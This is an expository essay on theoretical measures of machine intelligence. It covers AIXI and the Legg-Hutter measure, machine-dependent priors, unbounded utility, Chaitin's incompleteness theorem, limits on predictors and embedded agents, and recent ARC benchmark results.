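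| Task | Examples seen | Weakest hypothesis | Shortest hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

Bennett summarizes this as 1.1 to 5 times the generalization rate. Both extremes come from the trials with six examples, where success was rare. The factor of 5 compares success rates of 5 per cent and 1 per cent, and the difference behind the factor of 1.1 is well within the margin of error. The results are more convincing with 10 and 14 examples, where the weakest hypothesis succeeded about two to three times as often.

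The experiment does not test Solomonoff induction. Bennett's system measures length by counting the elements in a logical formula with a fixed vocabulary, whereas Solomonoff induction uses the length of a program on a universal machine. A different vocabulary could change which hypothesis is shortest. Solomonoff induction also keeps every program that fits the data instead of choosing only the shortest. The experiment covers two arithmetic tasks on 8-bit strings, which is a narrow basis for a general claim about learning.

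The proof depends on assuming that all tasks are equally likely. Solomonoff's prior instead assumes that sources with short programs are more likely. Neither assumption follows from logic, and each rule does best in the kind of world it assumes. The program-search experiment by Zenil and colleagues fits this pattern. Its predictions were 75 per cent correct when all compatible programs had equal weight, and 65 per cent correct when shorter programs had more weight. The researchers had picked their 48 targets in equal numbers from four families of programs, instead of drawing them with probabilities that fell with length, so a preference for short programs had little chance to improve the predictions.

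## Intelligence as success weighted by simplicity

A perfect predictor needs a goal and a way to compare actions before it can act. In 2000, Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an idealized agent that adds both to Solomonoff induction. Hutter's paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, also introduced an ordering of policies by intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter later turned the ordering into a numerical score in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They started from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

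### The measure and the agent that maximizes it

The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. A policy gives the agent's next action from the history so far, and an environment gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a player who keeps count of the results can do better.

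Let V(π, μ) be the total reward that policy π can expect in environment μ. The Legg-Hutter measure is

Υ(π) = sum of 2^-K(μ) × V(π, μ) over all computable environments μ,

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. The definition admits only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. By Kraft's inequality the weights also add up to at most 1, so every policy scores between 0 and 1.

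AIXI is the policy with the highest score. It first gives each environment the weight 2^-K(μ), then updates these weights by Bayes' rule after every observation and reward. At each step, it takes the action with the highest expected reward across all possible futures, assuming that its later actions will also be optimal. AIXI's top score is not independent evidence of its intelligence, because the agent and the measure use the same weights. AIXI is also uncomputable, so it cannot exactly model itself as one of its computable environments.

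Some simpler agents can be compared without computing Υ. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, has a very low score. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add at most 2^-1,000 to the score, while success in a single 20-bit environment could add about a millionth. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below an agent that only keeps a table of which action has earned the most after each observation. That agent ranks below one that also remembers its previous actions, since some very simple environments reward alternating between two buttons. An agent that plans two steps ahead ranks higher still, because it will climb a playground slide for the reward of sliding down, while an agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom.

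### Why simple environments count most

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter chose weights that halve with every extra bit of complexity, which they justify by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces these four numbers, but its fifth value is 58. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward the same preference for simplicity on average.

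The preference for simplicity can be disastrous in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to twenty banknotes in turn and asks "Yes or No?". Answering "Yes" wins each note until the thirteenth, when the questioner shoots anyone who says "Yes". Someone too dull to notice the pattern might survive by luck. The measure includes this game, but the program for it has to specify the exception, so the game has less weight than a version without the shooting.

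*Universal Intelligence* treats Occam's razor as generally accepted. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without Occam's razor to justify them, the weights are a choice about which environments matter, and different weights would rank agents differently.

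A complex environment can be easy. A world full of intricate events could take a very long program to specify and still give the agent the full reward whatever it does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity instead of difficulty because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about the world, not to the policies that succeed in it.

The agent's goal is part of the environment, because the environment's program determines when rewards arrive. Chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing are two different environments. The measure therefore gives the most weight to simple goals in simple worlds. By the addition rule for complexity, the length of the combined program is roughly the complexity of the world plus the complexity of the goal given the world. "Win" is a cheap goal once the program contains the rules of chess. A goal of reaching one arbitrary arrangement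 of the pieces might take 100 more bits, which would divide the weight by 2^100. An agent that pursued only such goals, however brilliantly, would have almost no measured intelligence. (Vanessa Kosoy's alternative measure fixes the goal first and asks how rarely a random policy does as well.)

### What fails when utility is unbounded

Even if each reward is at most 1, the total can be infinite, as it is when an agent receives one half in every cycle. One remedy is to discount later rewards. If each cycle counts for 95 per cent as much as the one before, the total is finite, but the agent effectively plans only about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter did not want the definition to depend on a discount rate, so they capped the total reward instead.

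Without a cap on utility, expected utility is no longer useful for comparing policies. For example, an agent's utility might be the number of gold coins it will ever see, and some environments will show it 2^N coins whatever it does. Suppose the program for such an environment takes 100 bits plus a self-delimiting code for N. For N = 1,000 the code takes 21 bits, so the environment has weight 2^-121 and contributes 2^1,000 × 2^-121 = 2^879 coins to the expected utility. For N = 1,000,000 the code takes 41 bits, and the contribution is 2^999,859 coins. The contributions grow without limit and are the same for every policy, so every policy has infinite expected utility.

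De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved a more general result. It holds for any prior, not just 2^-K, that gives every computable environment at least some computable minimum probability. Utility must be a function of the agent's perceptions, and a program must be able to certify perceptions with utility above any given level. Under these conditions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

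The proof converts a program that prints a number m into an environment that searches for perceptions worth at least m and shows them to the agent. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints. Like the Busy Beaver function, B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. In particular, it infinitely often exceeds one divided by the minimum probability of the corresponding environment. Infinitely many environments therefore contribute at least 1 each, so the sum cannot converge. Penalizing complexity more harshly does not make it converge, as long as the penalty is computable.

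De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the problem: a smaller set of environments, a utility that depends on something other than perceptions, an uncomputable utility, or a bounded one. Bounding the utility is the simplest. In an earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), de Blanc proved for a related setting that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

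Even when utility is bounded, a best policy may not exist. Suppose that pressing a button for the first time at step t is worth 1 − 1/t and never pressing it is worth 0. Waiting one more step before pressing is always better, but waiting forever is worth 0, so no policy is best. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) removes rewards from the environment and gives AIXI a utility function over whole histories, which separates the goal from the world. The paper requires this function to be continuous, which rules out cases like the button and roughly means that the distant future must matter less and less.

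### Changing the machine

The weights also depend on the universal machine. Consider two environments in which only the first action matters. Environment L gives a reward of 1 if the agent first presses the left button and 0 otherwise, and environment R gives 1 only for the right button. Agent A presses left and agent B presses right. Suppose the two agents get the same reward in every other environment, and that the shortest programs for L and R are 2 and 6 bits long on one universal machine, and 6 and 2 bits long on another.

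| Machine | Length of L | Length of R | Score of agent A | Score of agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 6 bits | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| Second | 6 bits | 2 bits | 1/64 | 1/4 |

Agent A is 16 times as intelligent as agent B on the first machine, and B is 16 times as intelligent as A on the second. No complexity differs by more than 4 bits between the machines. The invariance theorem allows this reversal, because an additive constant of c bits in K becomes a factor of up to 2^c in the weights. If complexities on two machines differ by up to 100 bits, a score of one half on one machine guarantees only a score of 2^-101 on the other.

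If these were the only environments, AIXI would press left when built on the first machine and right when built on the second. Each version would be the best possible agent by its own measure and the worst by the other's. The agent cannot learn from experience to avoid the mistake, because the two environments look identical until it has made its only important choice.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can alter the relative intelligence of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect can be.

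Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy π. They define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is small. The prior is still universal because every computable environment has positive weight.

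Suppose ε = 0.01 and π is the policy of always pulling the first of two levers. The first lever gives an average reward of 0.02, and the second would give 0.9. The threatening environment has 1/1.01, or about 99 per cent, of the total weight. The second lever's expected reward is therefore at most about 0.0099, since it can give a reward only if the threat is false. This is less than 0.02, so AIXI keeps pulling the first lever. Both hypotheses make the same predictions for an agent that pulls the first lever, so their relative weights never change. AIXI would try the second lever only if it expected the first to give less than about 0.01.

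Leike and Hutter conclude that, for any universal prior used in the measure, some other universal prior produces an AIXI that scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. They also conclude that for any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some universal prior puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. If the agent has a fixed lifetime of m steps, some prior even makes every policy equally good. The machine behind this prior uses m random bits to decide which of the agent's actions to flip. Every pattern of flips is equally likely, so the agent's choices have no effect on its expected reward.

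Researchers had also credited AIXI with Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy π has this property when the environments include all computable ones. If a rival does better than π in some environment, it must choose a different action from π after some history. Another environment reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π there. The program for this environment has to store only a finite history and one action, so it exists even when π is uncomputable. In the example with two buttons, R is such an environment for agent B.

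They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because its optimality depends on the choice of machine. This dependence limits AIXI more than it limits K, since a constant number of bits becomes negligible for long strings, but a single early action can determine all future rewards.

### Why prediction escapes the problem

Solomonoff induction also starts from a prior that depends on the machine, but its predictions do not affect the data it receives. Every hypothesis about the next bit is tested when that bit arrives. If a change of machine makes a deterministic source's program 100 bits longer, the limit on the number of errors rises by only 100, which hardly matters over a million bits. Solomonoff induction can therefore eventually predict well from any universal prior, although a very bad one can delay this.

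An agent's actions determine which data it receives. As Leike and Hutter note, AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but it may not learn what other actions would have earned. In the example with two levers, it learns to predict the first lever very well but never learns about the second. This can happen even when the agent's task is prediction. If AIXI earns 1 for every bit it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing. If it cares only about the next reward, the prospect of losing later rewards cannot influence it, and it succeeds.

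More exploration helps only partly. BayesExp, an agent that adds periods of exploration, has an average performance that approaches the best possible from the situations it reaches, on any universal machine. But an agent can meet this criterion by falling into an inescapable trap, where even the best policy earns very little. BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimates, are likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good criterion of optimality would be.

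### The search for a natural machine

A principled choice of machine would remove this dependence. Müller tried to derive one from how easily machines imitate each other, but the stationary distribution this required does not exist. Another proposal is to accept only machines that have a short interpreter on some reference machine. This limits how much bias a designer can hide in the machine, but choosing the reference machine raises the same problem.

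Requiring short interpreters in both directions does not exclude the dogmatic prior either. Leike and Hutter calculated both lengths. The dogmatic machine needs only −log ε extra bits to run the ordinary one, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. In the other direction, the interpreter's length is a constant plus the bits needed to describe the ordinary machine, the policy π and ε. This can also be short if π is a simple policy such as "do nothing".

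Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the number of states and symbols in the machine, but which machines are simplest by that measure depends on the design of computer assumed. One can also require a symmetric prior, which gives every environment the same weight as a copy with its rewards inverted. Any policy that ignores its rewards, such as acting at random, then scores exactly 1/2, so agents A and B can't gain by luck. Symmetry does not fix the relative weights of different pairs of environments, so the ranking of two agents that learn well in different kinds of environment can still reverse when the machine changes.

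A weaker defence of the measure is that a machine built without a particular policy in mind probably has no strong bias towards that policy. A program that punishes pressing left should be about as long as one that punishes pressing right, so the two penalties would roughly cancel. This is plausible for everyday programming languages, but it is a judgment, like Kolmogorov's expectation that reasonable machines roughly agree, and no theorem supports it.

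### Tests built on these ideas

A practical test has to replace K with something computable and use a finite number of tasks. José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, from the late 1990s, uses letter series such as a, d, g, j, where the answer is m. It grades each series by a variant of Levin's Kt, which counts running time as well as program length, and avoids series with another equally simple continuation. This defines an item's difficulty independently of how many people solve it. But the C-test measures only the ability to find patterns, because the answers do not affect what comes next.

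The Algorithmic IQ test also covers actions. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) introduced it to estimate Υ. The test generates random programs, treats each one as an environment, lets an agent interact with it for a fixed number of steps and averages the rewards. Random bits produce a given program of l bits with probability 2^-l, so a plain average already has the right weights. With 10,000 independent environments and rewards between 0 and 1, the standard error of the average is at most 0.005. More samples reduce this error, but the result still depends on the programming language, and very complex environments are almost never sampled.

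An agent can also get a high Υ without learning anything. Leike and Hutter point out that a table of AIXI's actions for the first k steps can score almost as well as AIXI if later rewards count for little. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, proposed a definition in 2019 that excludes this kind of success. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much it practiced.

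Chollet's formula uses algorithmic information. Let S be the shortest program that performs a task at the required level. Three quantities, each a fraction of K(S), determine the efficiency:

- The priors are the bits of S that the system already has before practice, (K(S) − K(S|system))/K(S).
- The experience is the bits of S that practice supplies, added up over the practice steps.
- The generalization difficulty is K(S|T)/K(S), where T is the shortest program that does best on the practice examples alone.

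If we ignore the weights for different tasks, the efficiency is the generalization difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience, averaged over tasks. Suppose K(S) is 100 bits and T leaves 40 of them undetermined. A system that starts with 20 bits and gains 20 from practice has an efficiency of 0.4/(0.2 + 0.2) = 1. One that starts with 75 bits and gains 5 has an efficiency of 0.4/(0.75 + 0.05) = 0.5, even if both reach the same skill level.

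The definition depends on the chosen set of tasks and, through K, on the machine. Also, nobody can compute K(S|system) for a large neural network. The ARC benchmarks are meant to control the priors instead, using new puzzles that require only basic concepts, such as objects and counting. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to another grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player must work out both the rules and the goal.

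Scores on both have risen quickly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.20 per task. In the results of December 4, 2026, the best entry reached 91.25 per cent and three other teams passed 85 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). On ARC-AGI-3, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports scores below 1 per cent for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, then leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table gives the later results that Faisal reports. The standard setup lets a model keep notes, and a provider adapter also preserves its earlier reasoning between moves.

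| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The large differences between the two columns come from the software around the model. OpenAI had already tripled an earlier model's score by changing two settings, as it describes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In the theory, a policy is the whole system that turns a history into an action, including its memory, so a model without its memory is a different agent.

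ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. The model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition system that also tests hypotheses with short series of actions, and stores confirmed and rejected rules in files. It scored 75.56 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without any training on the test games.

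These systems learn new games from little experience, which is one of the two terms in Chollet's denominator. The other term, their priors, remains unmeasured. A model trained on much of the internet may already contain most of the bits of a solution to a game it has never encountered. A 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, so much of the performance is possible without a large language model. ARC-AGI-2 is now largely solved, and the ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

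### Learned information as saved time

Neither Υ nor Chollet's formula counts the time an agent spends calculating. Legg and Hutter deliberately left out limits on computation, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain is smaller. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, by contrast, plots scores against cost per task and treats efficiency as part of intelligence.

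Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, argue that learning is valuable to agents because it saves time. They consider tasks with a reliable checker, such as finding a proof or writing code that passes a set of tests. If a solution exists, an agent that has learned nothing can find it by trying every candidate until one passes. Learning can therefore make the search faster, but it cannot improve the agent's eventual accuracy.

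The argument builds on a universal solver due to Levin and Solomonoff. It runs all programs side by side and gives each program of l bits a share 2^-l of the running time. If the best method for a task has l bits and takes time t, the solver needs at most about 2^l × t. For a 40-bit method that takes one second, this is about 35,000 years. Now suppose that past data already contain 30 of the 40 bits, so that the method has a 10-bit description given the data. The limit falls to 2^10 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Each bit of shared information halves the search time, which is the idea behind their theorem that

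log speed-up = I(h:D),

where h is the solution, D is the training data and the right-hand side is their algorithmic mutual information. Achille and Soatto extend the result from ordinary programs to random processes such as a language model writing out its reasoning. Under this theorem, the value of the data depends on how much they shorten the description of a solution. The length of the data's own description does not determine it.

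If a source q generates both the data and the tasks, the logarithm of the speed-up is at most K(q). Data from a source with a 100-bit program can therefore speed up search by a factor of at most 2^100, however much data there is. Data from a simple source are easy to predict but contain little that could help with new tasks. Achille and Soatto see this as reversing the usual preference for simplicity, since agents gain most from data with a complex source.

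Human text seems to be of this kind. According to Hilberg's law, an empirical conjecture about language, the information that two adjacent blocks of n tokens share keeps growing as n^β, for some β between 0 and 1. Achille and Soatto use a generalized form of the law to derive a log speed-up of T^β − βT/n^(1−β) for a solution of T tokens after training on n tokens. If β is 1/2 and T is 10,000, the log speed-up is 50 bits after ten thousand training tokens, 95 after a million and 99.5 after a hundred million, with diminishing gains toward a limit of 100 bits. The speed-ups are enormous because they are relative to a blind search, so they do not predict how much faster one trained model will be than another.

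Achille and Soatto also warn against benchmarks that ignore time. With unlimited computation, a system can reach perfect accuracy by brute force and learn nothing, which they compare to a savant. They propose to measure success per unit of time or computation. The Legg-Hutter measure would give the same score to a solver that takes 35,000 years and one that takes 17 minutes, because its environments wait for the agent to act. The two positions are compatible if Υ describes what an agent can achieve and speed describes how much time or computation it needs. But Achille and Soatto's results require a known checker or reward function, and they leave open the harder case in which an agent must also learn what counts as success.

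## What no computable mind can predict, prove or fully model

Solomonoff induction and AIXI are uncomputable, so any agent people can build falls short of them somewhere. Faster hardware and more memory can narrow the gap, but part of it follows from logic and would remain on any computer. That limit applies to people too, if human thought is computable.

### Proving that an explanation is the shortest

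Suppose someone has compressed a file x to 200,000 bits and wants to know whether a much shorter program could produce it. They could show that one exists by finding it, but ruling one out requires a proof that K(x) is large, and Chaitin's incompleteness theorem limits such proofs.

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a program to list all of the system's theorems. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is an example. By Chaitin's theorem, every consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic has a number L such that F cannot prove "K(x) > L" for any string x. L is roughly the length of the shortest program that lists F's theorems, plus a constant.

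The proof reuses the Berry search. A program goes through F's theorems until it finds one stating that some string has a complexity above L, then prints that string. Suppose that listing the theorems takes 5,000 bits and the rest of the search takes 500. If L is 6,000, writing it down takes another 27 bits, for 5,527 in total. If the search succeeded, this program would print a string y that F had proved to have no program of 6,000 bits or fewer. F includes enough arithmetic to trace any finite computation, so it would also prove that K(y) is at most 5,527, which is a contradiction. If F is consistent, it therefore has no such theorem, and the search runs forever.

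Bédard uses 5,000 bits as a possible value of L for ZFC. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) roughly estimates that L is at most 100,000 for most natural choices. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, but on that estimate ZFC cannot prove that any particular record's complexity exceeds 100,000. According to *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016), an algorithm can compute a suitable L from a description of the system, but no algorithm can produce, for every such system, a specific true statement "K(x) > L" that the system cannot prove. Tossing a coin enough times almost certainly gives an x that makes the statement true, but it doesn't provide a proof.

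No machine can therefore certify in general that it has found the shortest explanation of its data. It can still compare two explanations it has by counting their bits. New axioms help only if they add a comparable amount of information to the system. For example, an axiom stating that a particular coin-toss string s has a complexity above 900,000 would have to contain s, so adding it would lengthen the system's description by about a million bits.

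### Does the theorem limit machine mathematics?

In the abstract of *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin states that a formal system of N bits cannot exhibit any specific object with a complexity above N plus a constant. It also cannot determine more than N plus a constant bits of Ω, the probability that the universal machine halts when coin tosses supply its program.

Anyone who knew the first n bits of Ω could decide which programs of up to n bits halt. They would run all programs in rotation, add 2^-l to a total whenever a program of l bits halted, and wait until the total reached the known bits. Any program of n bits or fewer that was still running would never halt, because halting would push the total above Ω. Many mathematical problems are questions about halting. For example, a short program can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and it halts only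 if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Bédard notes that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, can also be stated as a halting question. The early bits of Ω would therefore settle both, but because the bits are incompressible, a system with a short description can determine only a few of them. Chaitin, whom Bédard quotes, infers that a fixed system captures only "an infinitesimal part of the richness of pure mathematics".

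A machine working from fixed axioms can still help prove important theorems, such as the Riemann hypothesis. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof uses no new mathematical principles. Sutherland (2026) lists its axioms in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and they are the three that Lean always provides: the axiom of choice and two technical axioms about when propositions, and members of equivalence classes, count as equal.

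Chaitin's theorem never ruled this out. It concerns lower bounds on complexity and bits of Ω. It does not determine whether the axioms can prove a given conjecture, and it does not limit the length of proofs. If each line has a few dozen characters, 17 million lines amount to billions of bits, far more than any estimate of L. But a short program could print a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by trying all possible texts, in order of length, until the checker accepted one. The program would need to contain only the checker and the statement to prove, so the proof it found would have low complexity, however long it was. Such a search would take too long, and Achille and Soatto's argument about the value of learning applies here, because information from past mathematics shortens the search.

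On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, according to Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The first version was more than 200 times as long as it needed to be. In principle, one could find the shortest formal proof by running the checker on every shorter text, provided the checker always finishes, but no such finite search works for K.

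*Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) describes a further result about a class of statements similar to Chaitin's. The probability that a statement of length n in this class is provable tends to zero as n grows, while the probability that it is true stays above some positive number. This supports the pessimistic reading less than it seems to, because mathematicians do not pick conjectures at random. The Riemann hypothesis came from a pattern in the primes, and conjectures that come from patterns may be provable far more often than random statements. The continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets, is an exception because ZFC can neither prove nor refute it, so one success does not show that every natural question has an answer within the axioms.

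According to the same survey, the philosopher Panu Raatikainen objects to Chaitin's interpretation because L depends strongly on the choice of universal machine. For example, a universal machine could be designed to run only programs that begin with a million zeros. On this machine every string has a complexity above a million, and even weak axioms can prove it. L is then more than a million, although the axioms are no more powerful than before. L therefore does not measure how much mathematics a system contains.

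### The sequence that does the opposite

Solomonoff induction learns to predict every computable source, but no program can carry it out. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg asked whether some simple program could do nearly as well. He defines a predictor as a program that reads the bits so far and always halts with a guess at the next one. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors, with no limit on how much time or data it uses.

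A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, the rule "always guess 0" learns any sequence that is all zeros from some point on, even if a million coin tosses come first. But every computable predictor gets every bit of some computable sequence wrong. We can construct this sequence by starting with the empty string and repeatedly running the predictor on the bits so far, each time adding the opposite of its guess.

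Suppose the predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 in a tie. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence begins with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next bit is 0. The counts are now tied, so it guesses 0 and the next bit is 1. The sequence continues as 101010…, and the predictor gets every bit wrong. A more sophisticated predictor would detect the alternation, but the same method produces a different sequence that it gets entirely wrong. Learning from the errors doesn't help, because the program for the sequence contains the entire predictor, including its way of learning. Giving probabilities instead of guesses doesn't help much either, because the program can estimate the probabilities and print the less likely bit, and the predictor then does no better than chance.

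The program for the opposite sequence consists of the predictor plus a short loop that flips its guesses. The sequence is therefore at most a constant number of bits more complex than the predictor. Let this constant be c, and suppose that a predictor p learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. Its opposite sequence is not among them, so that sequence has a complexity above n. It follows that

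K(p) > n − c.

If the loop takes 50 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence with complexity up to 1,000 bits must have a complexity above 950 bits.

Legg also shows that this is nearly enough. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that print an infinite sequence. A predictor that contains h can run all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have printed one bit more than it has seen. It then copies the next bit from one that matches the data. Programs that stall after a few bits can cause errors early on, but there are only finitely many of them, and they eventually drop out. For n = 1,000, writing down h takes about 1,020 bits. However, no fixed program can compute h, or otherwise construct predictors this powerful, for every n, because such a program would yield short predictors that violate the lower bound.

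Legg proves that, for any consistent formal system that can express the claim that a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, there is a limit on n above which the system cannot prove this claim for any predictor. This also follows from Chaitin's theorem if the system includes enough arithmetic to prove that every such predictor p has K(p) > n − c. A proof that p learns all these sequences would then give a proof that K(p) > n − c, which Chaitin's theorem rules out once n − c reaches L. Legg estimates that the limit on n is around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems and machines, equivalent to 125 characters of text.

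Legg concludes that the search for very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental, and extends this to agents that learn from rewards, since they also have to predict. This is right for guarantees that cover every sequence up to a given complexity. But another of Legg's results shows how unusual the troublesome sequences are. One fixed, simple predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth bit within 2^n steps for all large enough n. That includes any sequence a physical computer can produce at a usable speed. So a simple predictor exists for the sequences people actually encounter, but it is far too slow to use. It tries all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, so after 100 bits it needs about 2^202 steps for its next guess.

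For a fast predictor, the opposite sequence is a more practical concern. Each bit takes one run of the predictor and one flip, so the sequence is nearly as fast to compute as the predictor's guesses. A footballer with a copy of a robot goalkeeper's program could work out which way it will dive and shoot the other way every time.

### Agents inside their own world

An agent is part of the world it has to predict. If its memory holds m bits, it has 2^m possible states, too few to assign a different one to each possible arrangement of a world with more than m bits. The algorithmic mutual information between its memory and the world is at most about m bits, so when the world is incompressible, the agent's model must leave most of it out.

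In a compressible world with simple laws and a simple starting state, however, a small region can store the program for the whole world, including the region itself, just as some computer programs print their own source code. But an agent can't always use this program to compute its next action in advance, because it could then do the opposite and make the computed answer wrong. This is Legg's construction with a single agent as both the predictor and the opponent.

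Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise such agents in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. Their environment can run any algorithm, and each part of it changes according to its immediate surroundings. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is a finite pattern in the environment. It receives observations and acts through its boundary, and the environment's own laws carry out its calculations. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to an ordinary agent interacting with an environment that it only partly observes.

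The size of the agent's internal state limits what it can do. An agent with 10 binary cells, for instance, has 1,024 internal states. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and repeat itself from there. A larger agent has a higher limit, but it is always smaller than the world that contains it.

They propose a measure of how well such an agent keeps adapting, which they call interactivity:

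K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour).

Interactivity is low for an agent that always does the same simple thing, and also for one that acts at random. It is high when the agent's behaviour is complex but its past makes that behaviour much easier to describe. The maximum interactivity has proven upper and lower bounds that depend on the agent's capacity. There is also a proof that, for a practical version based on prediction errors, an agent that stops learning is no longer optimal. This second result comes largely from the choice of objective, because the practical version measures how much continued learning reduces the agent's errors and is therefore zero by definition once learning stops. An agent with a simpler goal, such as keeping a room warm, may have no reason to go on learning.

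Even with unlimited memory, AIXI cannot include itself among its hypotheses. These cover only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that only ever rise, and AIXI's own policy is harder to compute than that. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a world containing a second AIXI may therefore fall outside the first one's hypotheses. The usual proof that AIXI's predictions converge assumes that the true environment has a positive weight. Without this assumption, AIXI might still predict well, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

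Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine the most direct repair in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They compare the original AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. Their variant, joint AIXI, treats its actions and observations as a single sequence and predicts both from the universal prior, so its own actions become evidence about the world. If one hypothesis assigns a 90 per cent probability to the agent pressing left and another assigns 10 per cent, pressing left multiplies the odds of the first against the second by nine, even before the agent observes the result.

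Joint AIXI can fail to learn a trivial environment that copies each action back as the next observation. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for some endless sequence of actions, the total probability it gives to these copies falls to zero. The original AIXI always includes the copying environment as a hypothesis with a fixed positive weight, so the corresponding probability never falls below that weight. The failure depends on the fact that the universal prior's probabilities can add up to less than 1. When Wyeth and Hutter rescale the predictions for the next symbol to add up to 1, joint AIXI learns any deterministic environment. They leave open whether a similar result holds for random environments.

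The damaging sequence of actions is uncomputable and was chosen adversarially. Joint AIXI might never take those actions, so nobody knows whether it would go wrong in practice.

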